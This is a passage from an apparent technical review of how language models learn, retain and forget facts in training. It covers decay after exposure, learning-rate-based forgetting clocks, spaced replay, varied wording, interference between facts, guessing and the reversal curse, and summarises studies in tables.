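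The true losses are larger than the table shows. The first checkpoint came an average of 495 updates after the exposure, when the effect had already started to shrink, so at most 21% of the true peak effect survived.

An estimate of a language model's decay parameter has to include the learning rate at each exposure or use checkpoints taken during training. In a run like this one, simply comparing how well the final model recalls facts with recent and older last exposures would give a decay parameter close to zero, even though individual traces fade considerably.

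The decline also looks roughly similar to the one Chang and colleagues found for facts. For identical copies and word-for-word tests at the middle checkpoint, their line falls by 0.25 with each tenfold increase in time and reaches zero after about 25,000 steps. The table compares that line with the document results, setting the effect 495 updates after exposure to 100% in both cases.

| Updates since the exposure | Effect left in documents | Prediction from the line for facts |
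|---|---|---|
| 1,000–2,000 | 68% | 72% |
| 4,000–6,000 | 39% | 41% |
| 12,000–16,000 | 19% | 15% |

The close agreement must be partly luck, since the two experiments used different models, learning rates and numbers of copies. But it suggests that the slowing decline is not limited to invented facts or to the 1,500 steps that Chang and colleagues observed.

### Repeated copies and post-training

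Banaei and colleagues inserted some arXiv papers more than once, and the final effect grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of copies.

| Copies | Effect per token |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.023 |
| 2 | 0.040 |
| 4 | 0.080 |
| 8 | 0.159 |
| 16 | 0.328 |
| 32 | 0.726 |

Each level from 2 to 16 copies had only about 100 pairs, and the 32-copy level had 40, but the trend is very regular. The copies were spread over the stage. Bunching four copies into 1% of the stage lowered the average only slightly, from 0.080 to 0.076.

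This does not match the ACT-R equation, in which log-odds rise with the logarithm of the number of exposures. Under that equation, going from 16 to 32 copies would add as much as going from one to two, but here it added 24 times as much. The proportional growth must eventually stop, because a log-probability cannot rise above zero. Here, though, 32 copies only doubled the probability of the average token. The invented facts also gained about the same amount from each exposure after the first. So while an answer is still improbable, each exposure may add about the same amount to its log-probability.

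Before release, a model goes through post-training, which turns it into an assistant. Banaei and colleagues applied the official post-training recipe to both models. The average effect of a single exposure fell to 70% of its level before post-training after training on example conversations, rose back to 90% after training on human or machine preferences between answers, and was 89% after reinforcement learning on mathematics and instruction-following.

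Individual documents changed a lot in ways the average doesn't show. The correlation between a pair's effect before and after post-training was only 0.32. A forecast made before post-training would therefore have been much more accurate for a large group of documents than for a single one.

### Learning rate as the clock of forgetting

If a high learning rate makes a model forget faster, then the number of training steps is a poor measure of elapsed time. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose a better one in *Octen-WebGR*. They measured links from search queries to web pages, rather than facts or documents. Their main model has four billion parameters and identifies each of 201 million pages by a two-token code. Given the query "nyt connections", the model should produce the code for the *New York Times* puzzle page. Such a link resembles a fact, with the query as the subject and the page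 as the object.

For each exposure to a link, they calculated the cumulative learning rate, which is the sum of the learning rates at all later steps. After an exposure at step t in a run of T steps, it is

Λ = ηₜ₊₁ + ηₜ₊₂ + … + η_T

where η is the learning rate at each step. In one training round, the correct page stayed among the model's top ten answers if Λ was below about 0.29. Half of the links were forgotten at about 0.42, and practically all of them above 0.56.

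Counting steps would have overestimated forgetting in a later round, where some links had about 5,900 steps of training after their only exposure. At the peak learning rate of 0.0001, the learning rate summed over those steps would be 0.59, enough to forget nearly everything. But the learning rate was falling, so the sum was only about 0.30. The model still ranked the right page first for 88% of these links, as often as for links it had seen later.

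To see how much the learning rate schedule matters, suppose a run lasts 10,000 steps. In one version the rate stays at 0.0001, and in the other it falls linearly from 0.0001 to zero.

| Steps left after the exposure | Λ with a constant rate | Λ with a falling rate | Falling rate at the moment of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.00008 |
| 5,000 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.00005 |
| 2,000 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.00002 |

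If a link appears halfway through the run, 5,000 steps remain. With a constant learning rate, Λ is 5,000 × 0.0001, or 0.50, and the link is probably gone by the end. With a falling rate, the average over the remaining steps is 0.000025, so Λ is 0.125 and the link should survive. At the halfway point, only a quarter of the run's summed learning rate remains under the falling rate, compared with half under the constant rate.

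The link in the last row, seen 2,000 steps before the end, faces almost no forgetting under the falling learning rate, but the model may never learn it properly. Xu, Zhang and colleagues compared two versions of a training round with the same examples in the same order. They looked at links to familiar pages that the model saw once and that had nearly the same Λ afterward. Accuracy on these links rose by 6.2 percentage points over the previous round when the exposure came at 79% of the peak learning rate, but by only 0.3 points when it came at 35%. The model learned almost nothing from exposures at 20% of the peak or less. The best time for an exposure is late in training, but before the learning rate has fallen too far. Banaei and colleagues saw the same trade-off in documents.

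### Why a sum of learning rates might work

Xu, Zhang and colleagues trained with a version of Adam, so the size of an update depends mainly on the learning rate. The sum of the learning rates over later steps therefore indicates how far those steps have moved the weights. The further the weights move, the more the movement disturbs what the model stored earlier.

This explanation implies that batch size should not affect forgetting as long as Λ is the same. To test this, the researchers retrained a smaller model with batches from half to four times the original size and changed the learning rate in proportion. As Λ rose from about 0.035 to 0.21, the links in every version kept 67% to 72% of their gain on the first token of the code.

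The number of other links did not matter either. Links gained less on that token when the model had to learn 32 million pages instead of 8 million, but the difference disappeared when the researchers compared only links with the same amount of training after them. The smaller gain was therefore due to forgetting during the longer run, not a lack of capacity.

The clock also helps to explain a result about batch size in the experiment with invented facts. Chang and colleagues found that, for identical copies at the middle checkpoint, the gain would vanish about 37 times sooner, counted in tokens, when the batches were 16 times smaller. They concluded that small batches speed up forgetting, but smaller batches also take 16 times as many steps to cover the same number of tokens. Counted in steps at the same learning rate, the gain would vanish only about 2.3 times sooner.

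Xu, Zhang and colleagues argue that their clock also explains why OLMo's latest checkpoint forgot more slowly. The learning rate there was 2.35 times lower than at the middle checkpoint, so the gain should take 2.35 times as long to disappear. Across the six combinations of wording and test sentence, the lines that Chang and colleagues fitted reach zero 2.3 times later on average, but the ratios range from a third to almost five, so they support the explanation only weakly. A slower clock should also shift the line without changing its slope, but for identical copies the line was also flatter.

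The same arithmetic may explain why post-training erased so little in OLMo 2 1B. The learning rates add up to about 0.89 over the whole mid-training stage, 0.20 over the conversation training, and less than 0.01 over all the later stages. But the clock Λ can only grow, so it cannot explain why the effect recovered from 70% to 90% during preference training.

The thresholds of 0.29, 0.42 and 0.56 come from one model and one task, so there is no reason to expect the same values elsewhere. Even within the project, the benefit of late exposure varied. In one round, the model ranked the right page first for 45% of the links it saw while the learning rate was falling, compared with 30% of those it saw earlier. The difference was close to zero for heavily used links, and there was no difference in the next round, when the learning rate fell over a longer period. Xu, Zhang and colleagues also trained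 without weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all weights slightly at each step and could cause additional forgetting.

In a recall equation, the age of an exposure would be the cumulative learning rate since it happened, and each exposure would also need a weight for the learning rate at the time. Researchers can calculate both for any model with a published learning-rate schedule and a known data order.

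### Traces of recency inside the model

A model's internal state may also contain information about when it learned something. *Fresh in Memory* (Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger, 2025) looks for this information in activations, the numbers a model's layers compute as it reads a text. These are unrelated to base-level activation in ACT-R.

The researchers used facts about 16,000 famous people, such as when and where each was born. They replaced each name with a random string or an odd phrase like "prickly cyan mouse" so that the model couldn't draw on what it already knew. They then divided the people into six groups and trained Llama-3.2-1B on one group after another. Afterward, they asked the model about each person and recorded its activations.

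The average activations of the six groups lay along a line in training order. A simple classifier distinguished people in the first group from people in the last with about 90% accuracy, even for people not in its training data. After some extra training, the model itself could name the right group about 80% of the time. Differences in how confident the model was or how well it predicted the answers did not fully explain the order.

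When Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the model on an earlier group again, that group moved to the most recent end of the line. Groups the model had never seen were at the opposite end. Training on a group for 15 passes instead of five also moved it toward the recent end. Position on the line thus reflects both recency and the amount of training, which base-level activation combines into a single number. It is still unknown whether the line follows the ACT-R formula.

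Krasheninnikov and colleagues found a result that does not fit a simple measure of recency. They gave the model 30 more passes over all six groups mixed together, so that every group was equally recent. The classifier's accuracy fell to about 63%, but stayed above the 50% expected from guessing and hardly changed after the first few passes.

The experiment measured whether the model's activations show when it learned a fact, not whether it can still recall the fact. It also presented the people in six separate blocks. Ordinary training scatters exposures to one fact among exposures to millions of others, which may make a trace of their order much harder to find.

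## Do the spacing and wording of exposures matter?

Two facts can have the same number of exposures and be last seen at the same point in training, but differ in whether the earlier exposures were bunched together or spread out, and in whether the exposures repeated one sentence or stated the fact in many different ways. Wording makes a large difference to what a language model can recall, but nobody has yet shown that spacing does, mostly because the experiments on timing also change other things.

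A fair test of spacing would give every fact the same number of exposures, put the last exposure at the same training step, and vary only the gaps before it. It would also test the model some time after that last exposure, because in people the benefit of spacing appears only after a delay. Existing experiments fail to meet these conditions in different ways.

### Four copies of the same paper

Banaei and colleagues reran part of OLMo 2's training with four copies of each paper, either spread out or bunched into 1% of the stage, or about 240 updates. By the end, the bunched copies had a 6% smaller effect than the spread ones. The comparison covered 60 papers with bunched copies and about 100 with spread ones.

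Fading alone should not produce a difference between bunched and spread copies. The researchers distributed their insertions over the whole stage, so bunched copies were on average about as old as spread ones. If each copy adds to the effect independently, the average effect should be the same for both, however quickly the copies fade. A true spacing effect would mean that a second copy has less lasting effect when it closely follows the first.

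The 6% difference could easily be due to chance. The effect of four spread copies averaged 0.080 per token, and the published figures imply a standard deviation of about 0.054 across papers. If the effect varied as much across the bunched papers, the data are compatible with bunching doing anything from reducing the effect by 27% to increasing it by 16%.

A spacing effect as large as the one in humans could go undetected within that range. Suppose the last of four copies came 10,000 updates before the test. In Pavlik and Anderson's model, with the constants from their conference paper and one update as the unit of time, total strength would be about 21% lower if the copies were 80 updates apart than if they were 4,000 apart. The choice of unit is arbitrary, so this is only a rough guide to the effect size to look for.

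### Late exposures are not spaced exposures

Gao, Zhang and Sun (2026), in *Learning Under Forgetting*, studied timing with a mathematical model and, separately, with a small neural network. In the mathematical model, a memory is a single number, w, that starts at 0 and has a target of 1. An exposure closes a fraction η of the remaining distance, and at every step the memory loses a fraction d of its strength. A step with an exposure therefore changes w to

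(1 − d) × (w + η(1 − w))

and a step without one changes it to (1 − d) × w.

Gao and colleagues simulated 10,000 of these memories, some with far more exposures than others. After 100,000 updates, the most frequent ones were close to the target and the rarest were close to zero, with a gradual transition between them. The simulation didn't vary spacing, but the equation implies that two exposures close together leave a stronger memory than two far apart, if the time since the second is the same. For example, with η = 0.2, d = 0.01 and the second exposure 100 steps before the test, w at the test is 0.13 if the first exposure came one step before the second, and 0.11 if it came 50 steps before. Because all memories shrink at the same rate, w stays larger for the closer pair by the same proportion however long the test is delayed, so the model cannot produce the reversal found in people.

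For the neural experiment, Gao and colleagues trained a network with 13,880 weights to match 512 arbitrary codes to eight labels. Each run used 153,600 training samples, including 55,512 extra samples of 128 chosen codes. The extra samples came at the start, spread evenly throughout, or at the end, and each code had exactly the same number of exposures in all three schedules. The table shows results for runs in which weight decay shrank the weights by 1.2% at every step.

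| Timing of the extra samples | Probability of the right label, chosen codes | Probability of the right label, other codes |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| Evenly throughout | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| At the end | 0.72 | 0.14 |

The bunched samples did worst when they came first and best when they came last, so how late they came mattered here, not how they were spaced. The test also came immediately after training, when people too would do well on material they had just crammed. Training on the late bunch made the network lose most of what it had learned about the other codes.

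Without weight decay, the early and late schedules differed by only 0.02. The decay in the table is very strong. On its own, it would shrink a weight to less than a thousandth of its size over the run's 600 steps, whereas the settings that Banaei and colleagues list for OLMo 2 would shrink one by less than 9% over the whole stage. This effect might therefore be much smaller in a large language model.

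### Flashcard schedules for language models

Developers who update a finished model on new text often mix in some old text to limit forgetting, which is called replay. Two projects use rules borrowed from human spaced repetition to decide when to replay old examples.

*When to Review* (Atreya, Batra and colleagues, 2026) adapts SuperMemo-2, an algorithm for scheduling flashcards. Every training example, old or new, is scheduled for review at a particular training step. Just before the model trains on the example again, the program calculates perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts the text. If the model keeps doing fairly well on this measure, the gaps between reviews grow from 1 step to 6, 15 and 38. After a poor result, the gap goes back to 1.

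The researchers compared this schedule with three alternatives: no replay, random replay with the same planned share of old text (20%), and replay of the examples with the highest perplexity. The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions about old and new Wikipedia text for TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters.

| Method | Old text | New text |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 54.3% | 13.1% |
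| No replay | 11.7% | 17.0% |
| Random replay | 25.2% | 13.6% |
| Hardest examples first | 27.4% | 38.8% |
| Spaced repetition | 49.0% | about 20% |

For a Llama model with three billion parameters, the advantage over random replay on old text was smaller, 51.6% against 46.2%.

These gains are poor evidence of a spacing effect. According to the paper's appendix, the questions came from articles held out of the training data, so the reviews would not have covered the tested articles. Guessing among the four answer choices would give 25%, so a score of 11.7% suggests that the model often failed to give a valid answer, which is a different problem from forgetting facts.

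The run may also have been too short for the schedule to space exposures much. With the published batch size of 512, one pass through the 31,729 new examples takes about 77 steps. That leaves room for about 7,900 old examples, a quarter of the old corpus, so most old examples would not have appeared at all. The published settings also list 200 warm-up steps, more than the whole run would contain, so they may not describe the actual runs exactly.

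The baseline that replays the hardest examples separates the effect of focusing on weak items from the effect of scheduling. It did much better than spaced repetition on new text but much worse on old text, so the two methods had similar overall scores, 33.1% and 34.6%. The comparison with random replay does not isolate the effect of spacing, because Atreya and colleagues changed which examples were replayed as well as when.

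Lu, He and colleagues (2026), in *MSSR*, separately tested the choice of examples to replay and the timing of replay. They fine-tuned models on general instructions, then school mathematics, then competition mathematics. Their method estimates a memory strength for each old example, which falls exponentially, faster when the model predicts the example badly and more slowly after successful consolidation. One component of the method replays examples with low memory strength more often, and the other gradually lengthens the intervals between replay sessions.

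The table gives average scores on a general knowledge test and two mathematics tests.

| Model | No replay | Fixed intervals | Expanding intervals | Weak examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 48.5 | 49.2 | 49.6 | 49.9 | 50.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.5 | 53.0 | 53.2 | 53.4 | 54.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 52.1 | 52.8 | 54.0 | 53.8 | 54.5 |

On average across the three models, expanding the intervals gained 0.6 points over fixed intervals, choosing weak examples gained 0.7, and doing both gained 1.6. The component that expands the intervals also reduces the share of old examples over time, so the 0.6-point gain may not come from spacing alone.

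In a narrower comparison of intervals, Lu and colleagues report 76.1% accuracy for a constant gap of 3 and 78.5% for gaps of 1, 2, 4, 7 and 15. A second table gives 84.6% and 89.1% for what looks like the same comparison. The schedules also differ in the number of reviews, since over 30 units of time the constant gap allows ten and the expanding gaps only five. Most of the tests measure skills such as solving equations, which a model can practice on many different problems, so they provide little evidence about when to repeat a single fact.

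### Sixteen exposures in different words

The evidence on wording is much stronger. Xu and colleagues tested it with Octen-WebGR, their system for linking search queries to web pages. They gave a model with 0.6 billion parameters 16 exposures to each of 3.8 million pages. Each page was paired with two queries, eight times each, in one run and with 16 different queries, once each, in the other. The exposures were at the same positions in both runs, so their timing could not explain any difference.

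The researchers then tested the model on 2,597 queries it had never seen. It ranked the right page first for 12.0% of them before this training, 18.6% after training on repeated queries, and 30.6% after training on varied queries. About three quarters of the test queries resembled one of the page's 16 training queries, and on these, varied training beat repetition by 13.5 points. It also helped on the rest, where accuracy was 14.0% with varied queries and 6.8% with repeated ones.

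In another experiment, Xu and colleagues raised the number of exposures per query from 2 to 16. Accuracy on the practiced queries rose from 20.5% to 67.4%, but accuracy on unseen queries about the same set of pages fell from 17.9% to 14.5%. Someone who predicted recall from the exposure count alone would have wrongly expected accuracy on the unseen queries to rise.

Chang and colleagues found no such advantage for varied wordings of invented facts, but they measured only the probability of a given phrase. That probability can rise without the model learning to answer a new question, so the two results need not conflict.

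### Varied restatement at scale

In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) had a model write its own study material. Given a document, the model proposes ways to study it, such as putting events on a timeline, linking them to related facts or making up a quiz. It then carries out each proposal, and the results become training text.

The test used 3,449 difficult factual questions whose answers are in Wikipedia. Llama 3.1 8B was trained for 20,000 steps on either the relevant articles or text generated from them. Each kind of generated text contained about four billion words.

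| Training text | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 7.4% |
| Original articles, repeated | 15.9% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% |
| Generated questions and answers | 47.9% |
| Active Reading, without knowledge of the test | 63.3% |
| Active Reading, told what kind of test to expect | 66.3% |

Paraphrasing soon stopped helping as the amount of text grew, while Active Reading kept improving up to four billion words. Better coverage of the answers was not the main reason, because when Lin and colleagues checked 100 questions, the method that generated questions and answers had the best coverage. Active Reading produced the least repetitive text, measured by how many short runs of words the generated documents shared. This fits the idea that variety helps, but the methods also differ in other ways, and nobody counted how many times each one stated a given fact.

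The researchers also applied the method to all six million articles of English Wikipedia. They generated a trillion tokens and trained the same model on them four times, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text. On the full version of the test, which includes questions from outside Wikipedia, accuracy rose from 7.3% to 23.5%, compared with 17.1% for a Llama model with 405 billion parameters. The gain on more ordinary questions was small, from 29.0% to 31.2% on a test built from Google searches. Varied restatement helped most with obscure facts, but it added an enormous number of exposures.

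### The wording of later facts

How long a model keeps a fact can also depend on how other facts are worded. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3-4B invented facts one at a time, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. For each fact, they either repeated one statement in two formats or used 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions and short scenarios. After 20 facts, the model correctly answered 1% of questions about the first 19 if all the training had been repetitive, and 46% if all of it had been varied.

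The researchers taught the model one original fact and then ten others. They varied the wording of the original fact and of the later ones separately, to see which mattered. They did this for 24 original facts, with three runs each.

| Wording of the original fact | Ten later facts repeated | Ten later facts varied |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Varying the later facts improved accuracy on the original fact by 37.6 percentage points. Varying the original fact had no clear effect on how well the model retained it, although it helped the model use the fact right after training. When the researchers extended repetitive training from 24 steps to 192, the model still did well on direct questions but did not consistently improve on questions that required applying the fact.

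A likely reason for the forgetting is that repeating one sentence keeps pushing the weights in the same direction. O'Neill and colleagues report that 24 steps on a repeated sentence produced a larger net change in the weights than 24 steps on varied examples. They did not control for this difference, so varied wording may protect older facts mainly by moving the weights less. The cumulative learning rate is the same in both cases, so the net distance the weights have moved might be a better measure of elapsed training.

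The model partly retained the forgotten facts. In 54 cases, it failed every question about a fact it had learned by repetition, yet a sentence stating the fact kept a median of 69% of the log-probability it had gained. About 69% of the wrong answers in these cases contained material from a later fact. Newer facts seem to have replaced older ones in the model's answers more than they erased them.

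This kind of training is harsher than pretraining, where text on millions of other subjects comes between exposures. Even after training on 20 varied facts, the model's average score on unrelated tasks had dropped from 81.0% to 62.3%. Later wording may matter much less when no single sentence dominates a long run of updates.

### What the human spacing model can and cannot predict

Pavlik and Anderson's model uses only the times of the exposures. It can account for the advantage of late exposures in the small network. It also predicts a benefit of spacing after a long delay, but the OLMo 2 experiment was too small to settle this. The gains from the two replay methods do not confirm the prediction either, because a review program that picks out weak items can do well even if spacing has no effect.

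The model has no term for wording. With the same timing, it would assign a page the same strength after 16 different queries as after two queries repeated eight times each. Older theories in which repetition links an item to more situations come closer to capturing the effect of wording, since each new query gives the language model another way to retrieve the page. An equation for language models could include this effect by giving more weight to exposures whose wording resembles the question.

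The human model also doesn't represent what the learner studies between the last exposure and the test. Pavlik and Anderson's model counts time more slowly between sessions as a crude allowance for reduced interference, but it would predict the same forgetting of an earlier memory after ten repetitive facts as after ten varied ones if they took the same time. A forecast for a language model would need to account for what the later training text contained as well as how much of it there was.

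## What else decides whether a fact is recalled?

A model can fail to recall a fact that appeared thousands of times in its training data, yet correctly answer a question about one that hardly appeared. This happens because recall depends on the other facts the model has learned, how someone asks the question, and later training, as well as the fact's own exposure history.

### Cues shared by many facts

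ACT-R already has a term for one of these causes. The recall equation used only base-level activation, B, which is the same whatever the question. The full theory adds the effect of the cues in the question, so that the total activation of a memory is

A = B + W₁(S − ln fan₁) + W₂(S − ln fan₂) + …

A cue's fan is the number of facts it connects to. S is the greatest strength an association can have. The weights W₁, W₂ and so on add up to a fixed total. With two cues and a total of 1, each weight is 0.5. The probability of recall then depends on A instead of B.

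The term explains the fan effect, which John Anderson reported in 1974. People studied statements that put a person in a place, and later judged whether they had seen a given pair. The more statements a person or place appeared in, the longer the judgment took. In the equation, raising one cue's fan from 1 to 10 lowers activation by 0.5 × ln 10, or 1.15. With s = 0.4, a 90% chance of recall would drop to 34%.

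For language models, this suggests that a subject's fame can both help and hurt recall. France appears with its capital far more often than Palau does, but France also connects to many more facts. If one country has ten times as many exposures per fact as another, and ten times as many facts, its B is higher by 2.30 but its cue term is lower by 1.15, which cancels half of the advantage. If fan tends to grow in proportion to exposures, a plot of recall against exposures would be only half as steep as the true effect of exposure. That could be another reason the curves from natural training data are so shallow. To check, researchers would have to count how many facts about each subject appear in the training text and how often each one appears.

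The existing tests of the fan effect do not do this. Roberts, Moore and colleagues ran the first one in *Large Language Model Recall Uncertainty is Modulated by the Fan Effect* (2024). They used typicality as a stand-in for fan, since a typical bird such as a robin shares more features with other birds than a penguin does. They put a list of birds in the prompt and asked whether a certain bird was on it. A fan effect should make a model less sure that a typical bird is absent. Two of the six models, Mistral and SOLAR, showed this pattern, but only for birds that were absent from the list, and only after the researchers excluded answers below a probability cutoff they had chosen from the results. The models had learned typicality in training, but the question was about a list in the prompt.

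Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, also tested facts supplied in the prompt. In their largest experiment, GPT-4.1 read 980 invented pairs of an object and a location, with each object or location appearing in 1 to 20 pairs. It then judged those pairs and 980 new ones made by recombining the same objects and locations. The researchers repeated this five times with new material.

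| Fan | Studied pairs the model accepted | Recombined pairs the model accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.0% | 16.9% |
| 20 | 98.8% | 52.5% |

As the fan increased, the model's average log-odds of accepting a studied pair rose from 6.6 to 8.3, whereas ACT-R predicts that the evidence for studied pairs should weaken. The log-odds for recombined pairs rose from −4.7 to about 0. Cao and colleagues note that this pattern fits another family of theories, in which a pair feels familiar if it resembles many studied pairs at once. The human evidence is mixed. In one older experiment, people accepted more false pairs as the fan increased but still recognized the true ones, much like GPT-4.1. In another, recognition of true pairs also fell, from 98% to 90%.

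The researchers plan to fit ACT-R to these results but have not yet done so. Even a good fit would be weak evidence about recall from the weights, because GPT-4.1 had access to the studied pairs whenever it judged one.

### Frequent facts that crowd out rare ones

A frequent fact can also interfere with recall of a rare one. "Happy New Year" is much more common than "Happy Groundhog Day", so a model that reads "Happy Groundhog" might continue with "Year". *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li et al., 2025) calls this overshadowing. The model responds as if the distinctive word were missing and gives the answer that usually follows the words the two phrases share.

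To measure the effect, they trained models from scratch on artificial sequences of tokens. For every rare sequence, the data contained between 2 and 100 copies of a frequent one that shared some of its tokens. They then divided the rate at which the model gave the frequent answer to the rare prompt by the rate at which it gave that answer to the frequent prompt. This error rate rose linearly with the logarithm of the ratio between the two sequences' frequencies. A model could therefore recall a fact with 100 exposures fairly reliably if a competing fact had 200, but be much more likely to give the competing answer if that fact had 10,000.

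Errors were also more common when the distinctive words made up a smaller share of the prompt. For example, when asked for a famous singer in North Korea, a model answered Kim Jong Un, who is a politician. The word "singer" was the only part of the prompt that ruled him out.

Zhang and colleagues found more overshadowing in larger models, which seems to contradict the evidence that larger models recall rarer facts. Larger models may do better on rare facts mainly when capacity is scarce. In this experiment, even the smallest model had more than enough capacity, because the artificial training set had at most about 20 million tokens.

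An overshadowed fact can sometimes be recovered. The researchers compared a model's predictions with and without the distinctive words, then boosted whatever those words contributed. This improved factual accuracy on their own test by 27.9% without further training, so the weights must have held some information about the rare facts.

In ordinary question answering, competition between facts explains only some of the errors. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) found that 40% to 70% of models' wrong answers were more popular than the right answer. Some of this would be expected even without competition, because when the right answer is obscure, most other names are more popular. A more specific test is whether the wrong answer appears with the subject of the question more often than the right one does, which was true of only 20% to 40% of the errors.

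### Choosing wrongly between known facts

In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tried to separate missing knowledge from competition between associations. They wrote 2,925 questions, each of which named two similar scientists, gave a description that fitted both, and added a fact that ruled one out. For example, if the physicist described did not formulate special relativity, the answer is Enrico Fermi rather than Einstein. They also asked about the deciding facts separately.

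With little time to reason, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered both separate questions correctly for 76% of the pairs but still chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those cases. With more reasoning, that figure fell to 2.6%. When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, six of the eight model settings made no errors, and the worst had an error rate of 3.4%. The models could compare two people well enough, but they sometimes failed to use a fact they could recall when making the choice.

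Hu and colleagues propose that a model favors whichever association was more frequent in training, even if the prompt rules it out. They could not test this directly, because the developers of these models do not publish their training data. They did test whether the models simply preferred famous scientists, measuring fame by Wikipedia page views, article length and links. The models erred less often when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. GPT-5.2 erred on 8.2% of those questions and 13.5% of the others. Fame is therefore a poor guide to these errors. Nobody has counted how often specific associations, such as Einstein with relativity, appear in the training data, and their frequency may still explain the errors.

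*On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts* (2024) found that a subject's page views were only weakly related to errors on facts a model had learned.

### Facts learned in another language

A model can recall a fact that is rare in one language because it learned the fact from text in another. OLMo recalled some facts in languages other than English even though their counts fell below the frequency thresholds set by Liu and colleagues, who attribute most of these cases to English text.

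Such answers were concentrated in a few relations, especially a place's continent and a person's religion. In languages with non-Latin alphabets, these relations also included a musician's instrument and a product's manufacturer. Languages written in the Latin alphabet benefited across more relations, such as citizenship, probably because many names look alike in these languages. Bulgaria, for instance, is "Bulgària" in Catalan and "Bulgaristan" in Turkish.

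As evidence of transfer, Liu and colleagues compared the model's activations for each question with its activations for the English version. These activations were more similar for rare facts that the model recalled than for rare facts that it did not. But in Arabic, Greek and Korean, the model was already recalling more than 60% of the facts in the first group by training step 20,000, and a clear difference in similarity emerged only after about step 50,000. The similarity may therefore be partly a result of recall rather than its cause.

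"Low frequency" is also a loose label here. The Arabic threshold was so high that nearly every fact the model recalled in Arabic counted as a surprise.

A better forecast would add up a fact's exposures across languages, with a lower weight for languages other than the one in the question. English exposures clearly count for much less than exposures in the question's language. Otherwise, the model would have recalled nearly as many facts in Arabic as in English.

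### Correct guesses

Continent and religion are also among the easiest relations to guess, because they have so few possible answers. If a model recalls a share k of the facts and guesses the rest with a success rate of g, its accuracy is

k + (1 − k) × g

Suppose a test asks which continent each place is in, and a model recalls 20% of the answers and says "Europe" for the rest. If 40% of the remaining places are in Europe, it scores 52%. A model that recalls 20% of capitals will score close to 20%, because a blind guess at a capital is almost never right. The two scores differ by about 32 points, although the share of facts recalled is the same.

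Names can also reveal answers. "Toyota Corolla" contains the manufacturer's name, and an Italian-sounding name suggests Italian citizenship. Mallen and colleagues suspected that their models were using such clues, and Liu and colleagues did not test for them. A test could ask the same questions about invented subjects with similar names. The model can't have seen facts about these subjects, so its score would show how well it can do using only clues and common answers.

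Guessing also distorts the recall curve. The recall equation with guessing becomes

P = g + (1 − g) / (1 + exp((τ − B)/s))

Suppose an increase in B raises the chance of real recall from 10% to 50%, which multiplies the odds by 9. If g, the chance of guessing correctly when recall fails, is 40%, measured accuracy rises from 46% to 70%, which multiplies the odds by only 2.7. A researcher who ignored guessing would therefore overestimate s and conclude that exposure matters less than it does. The effect is strongest for rare facts, where the model can do little besides guess. Since g varies widely between relations, a forecaster should estimate it separately for each one.

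### Questions in an unfamiliar form

A model can fail to recall even a well-learned fact when answering some questions. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) demonstrated this in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, using facts with identical exposure histories. They further trained two copies of Pythia-410M, a small language model, on the capitals of 1,000 invented countries. One copy was trained only on statements such as "The capital of A is B", while the other was also trained on the same facts written as questions, dialogues, commands and labeled entries. They then trained both copies in the same way on another 1,000 capitals, presented only as statements.

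The table shows how often each copy produced the capitals from the second set. Only the first of these requests had appeared in either stage of training.

| Request | Trained first on statements only | Trained first on five forms |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| The capital city of X is | 88.5% | 88.5% |
| X's capital is | 3.9% | 16.5% |
| X capital: | 0.0% | 22.7% |
| The capital of X: | 2.4% | 99.3% |
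| - Capital of X: | 0.0% | 97.7% |

More exposures did not help. When Jang and colleagues made the second stage four times as long, the first copy still got 0% on the last request. Practice with other facts did help. Earlier training on currencies raised average accuracy on the last two requests from 1% to 94%, and even training on capitals with wrong answers raised it to 68%.

The difference lies in the model's activations just before the answer. When the researchers inserted these activations from a request that worked into the last request in the table, accuracy rose from 0% to 96%. Activations from a request about a different country worked almost as well. The first copy had therefore stored the capitals, but the request didn't produce the activations the model needed to recall them.

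Larger models with broader training should have less trouble. Qwen2.5-1.5B could already answer 60% of the requests in the last form after training on statements only. The experiment also used rigid templates, while natural text states facts in many ways. But it shows that a fact's own exposure history can, in principle, be insufficient to predict recall, because recall also depends on the forms in which other facts appeared in training. In the recall equation, each kind of question would then have its own threshold τ.

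### Facts in reverse

The best-known failure of this kind is the reversal curse, which Berglund and colleagues described in 2023. A model trained on "A is B" often cannot answer a question that gives B and asks for A. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) traces this to next-token prediction. A sentence that mentions Palau before Ngerulmud trains the model to predict Ngerulmud from Palau, but does not directly train the reverse.

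Researchers can reduce the problem by also training on reversed text, or by hiding words anywhere in a sentence and having the model fill them in. These methods do not seem to make the model store a single fact that it can use in both directions. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared several such methods on four tests. Models could answer reversed questions only if training had explicitly made them predict the first name as well as the second. Their activations suggested that they had stored the two directions as separate entries.

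The curse has not gone away in large commercial models, as Calderon and colleagues' tests of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 showed.

Co-occurrence counts ignore which entity a sentence names first. This matters most for rare facts. Suppose nine out of ten sentences about capitals name the country first. A fact with 50 exposures will almost certainly appear in the other order at least once, but a fact with five exposures has a 59% chance of never doing so. A better forecast would count the two orders separately for each fact and use the count that matches the question.

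### Early exposure and later training

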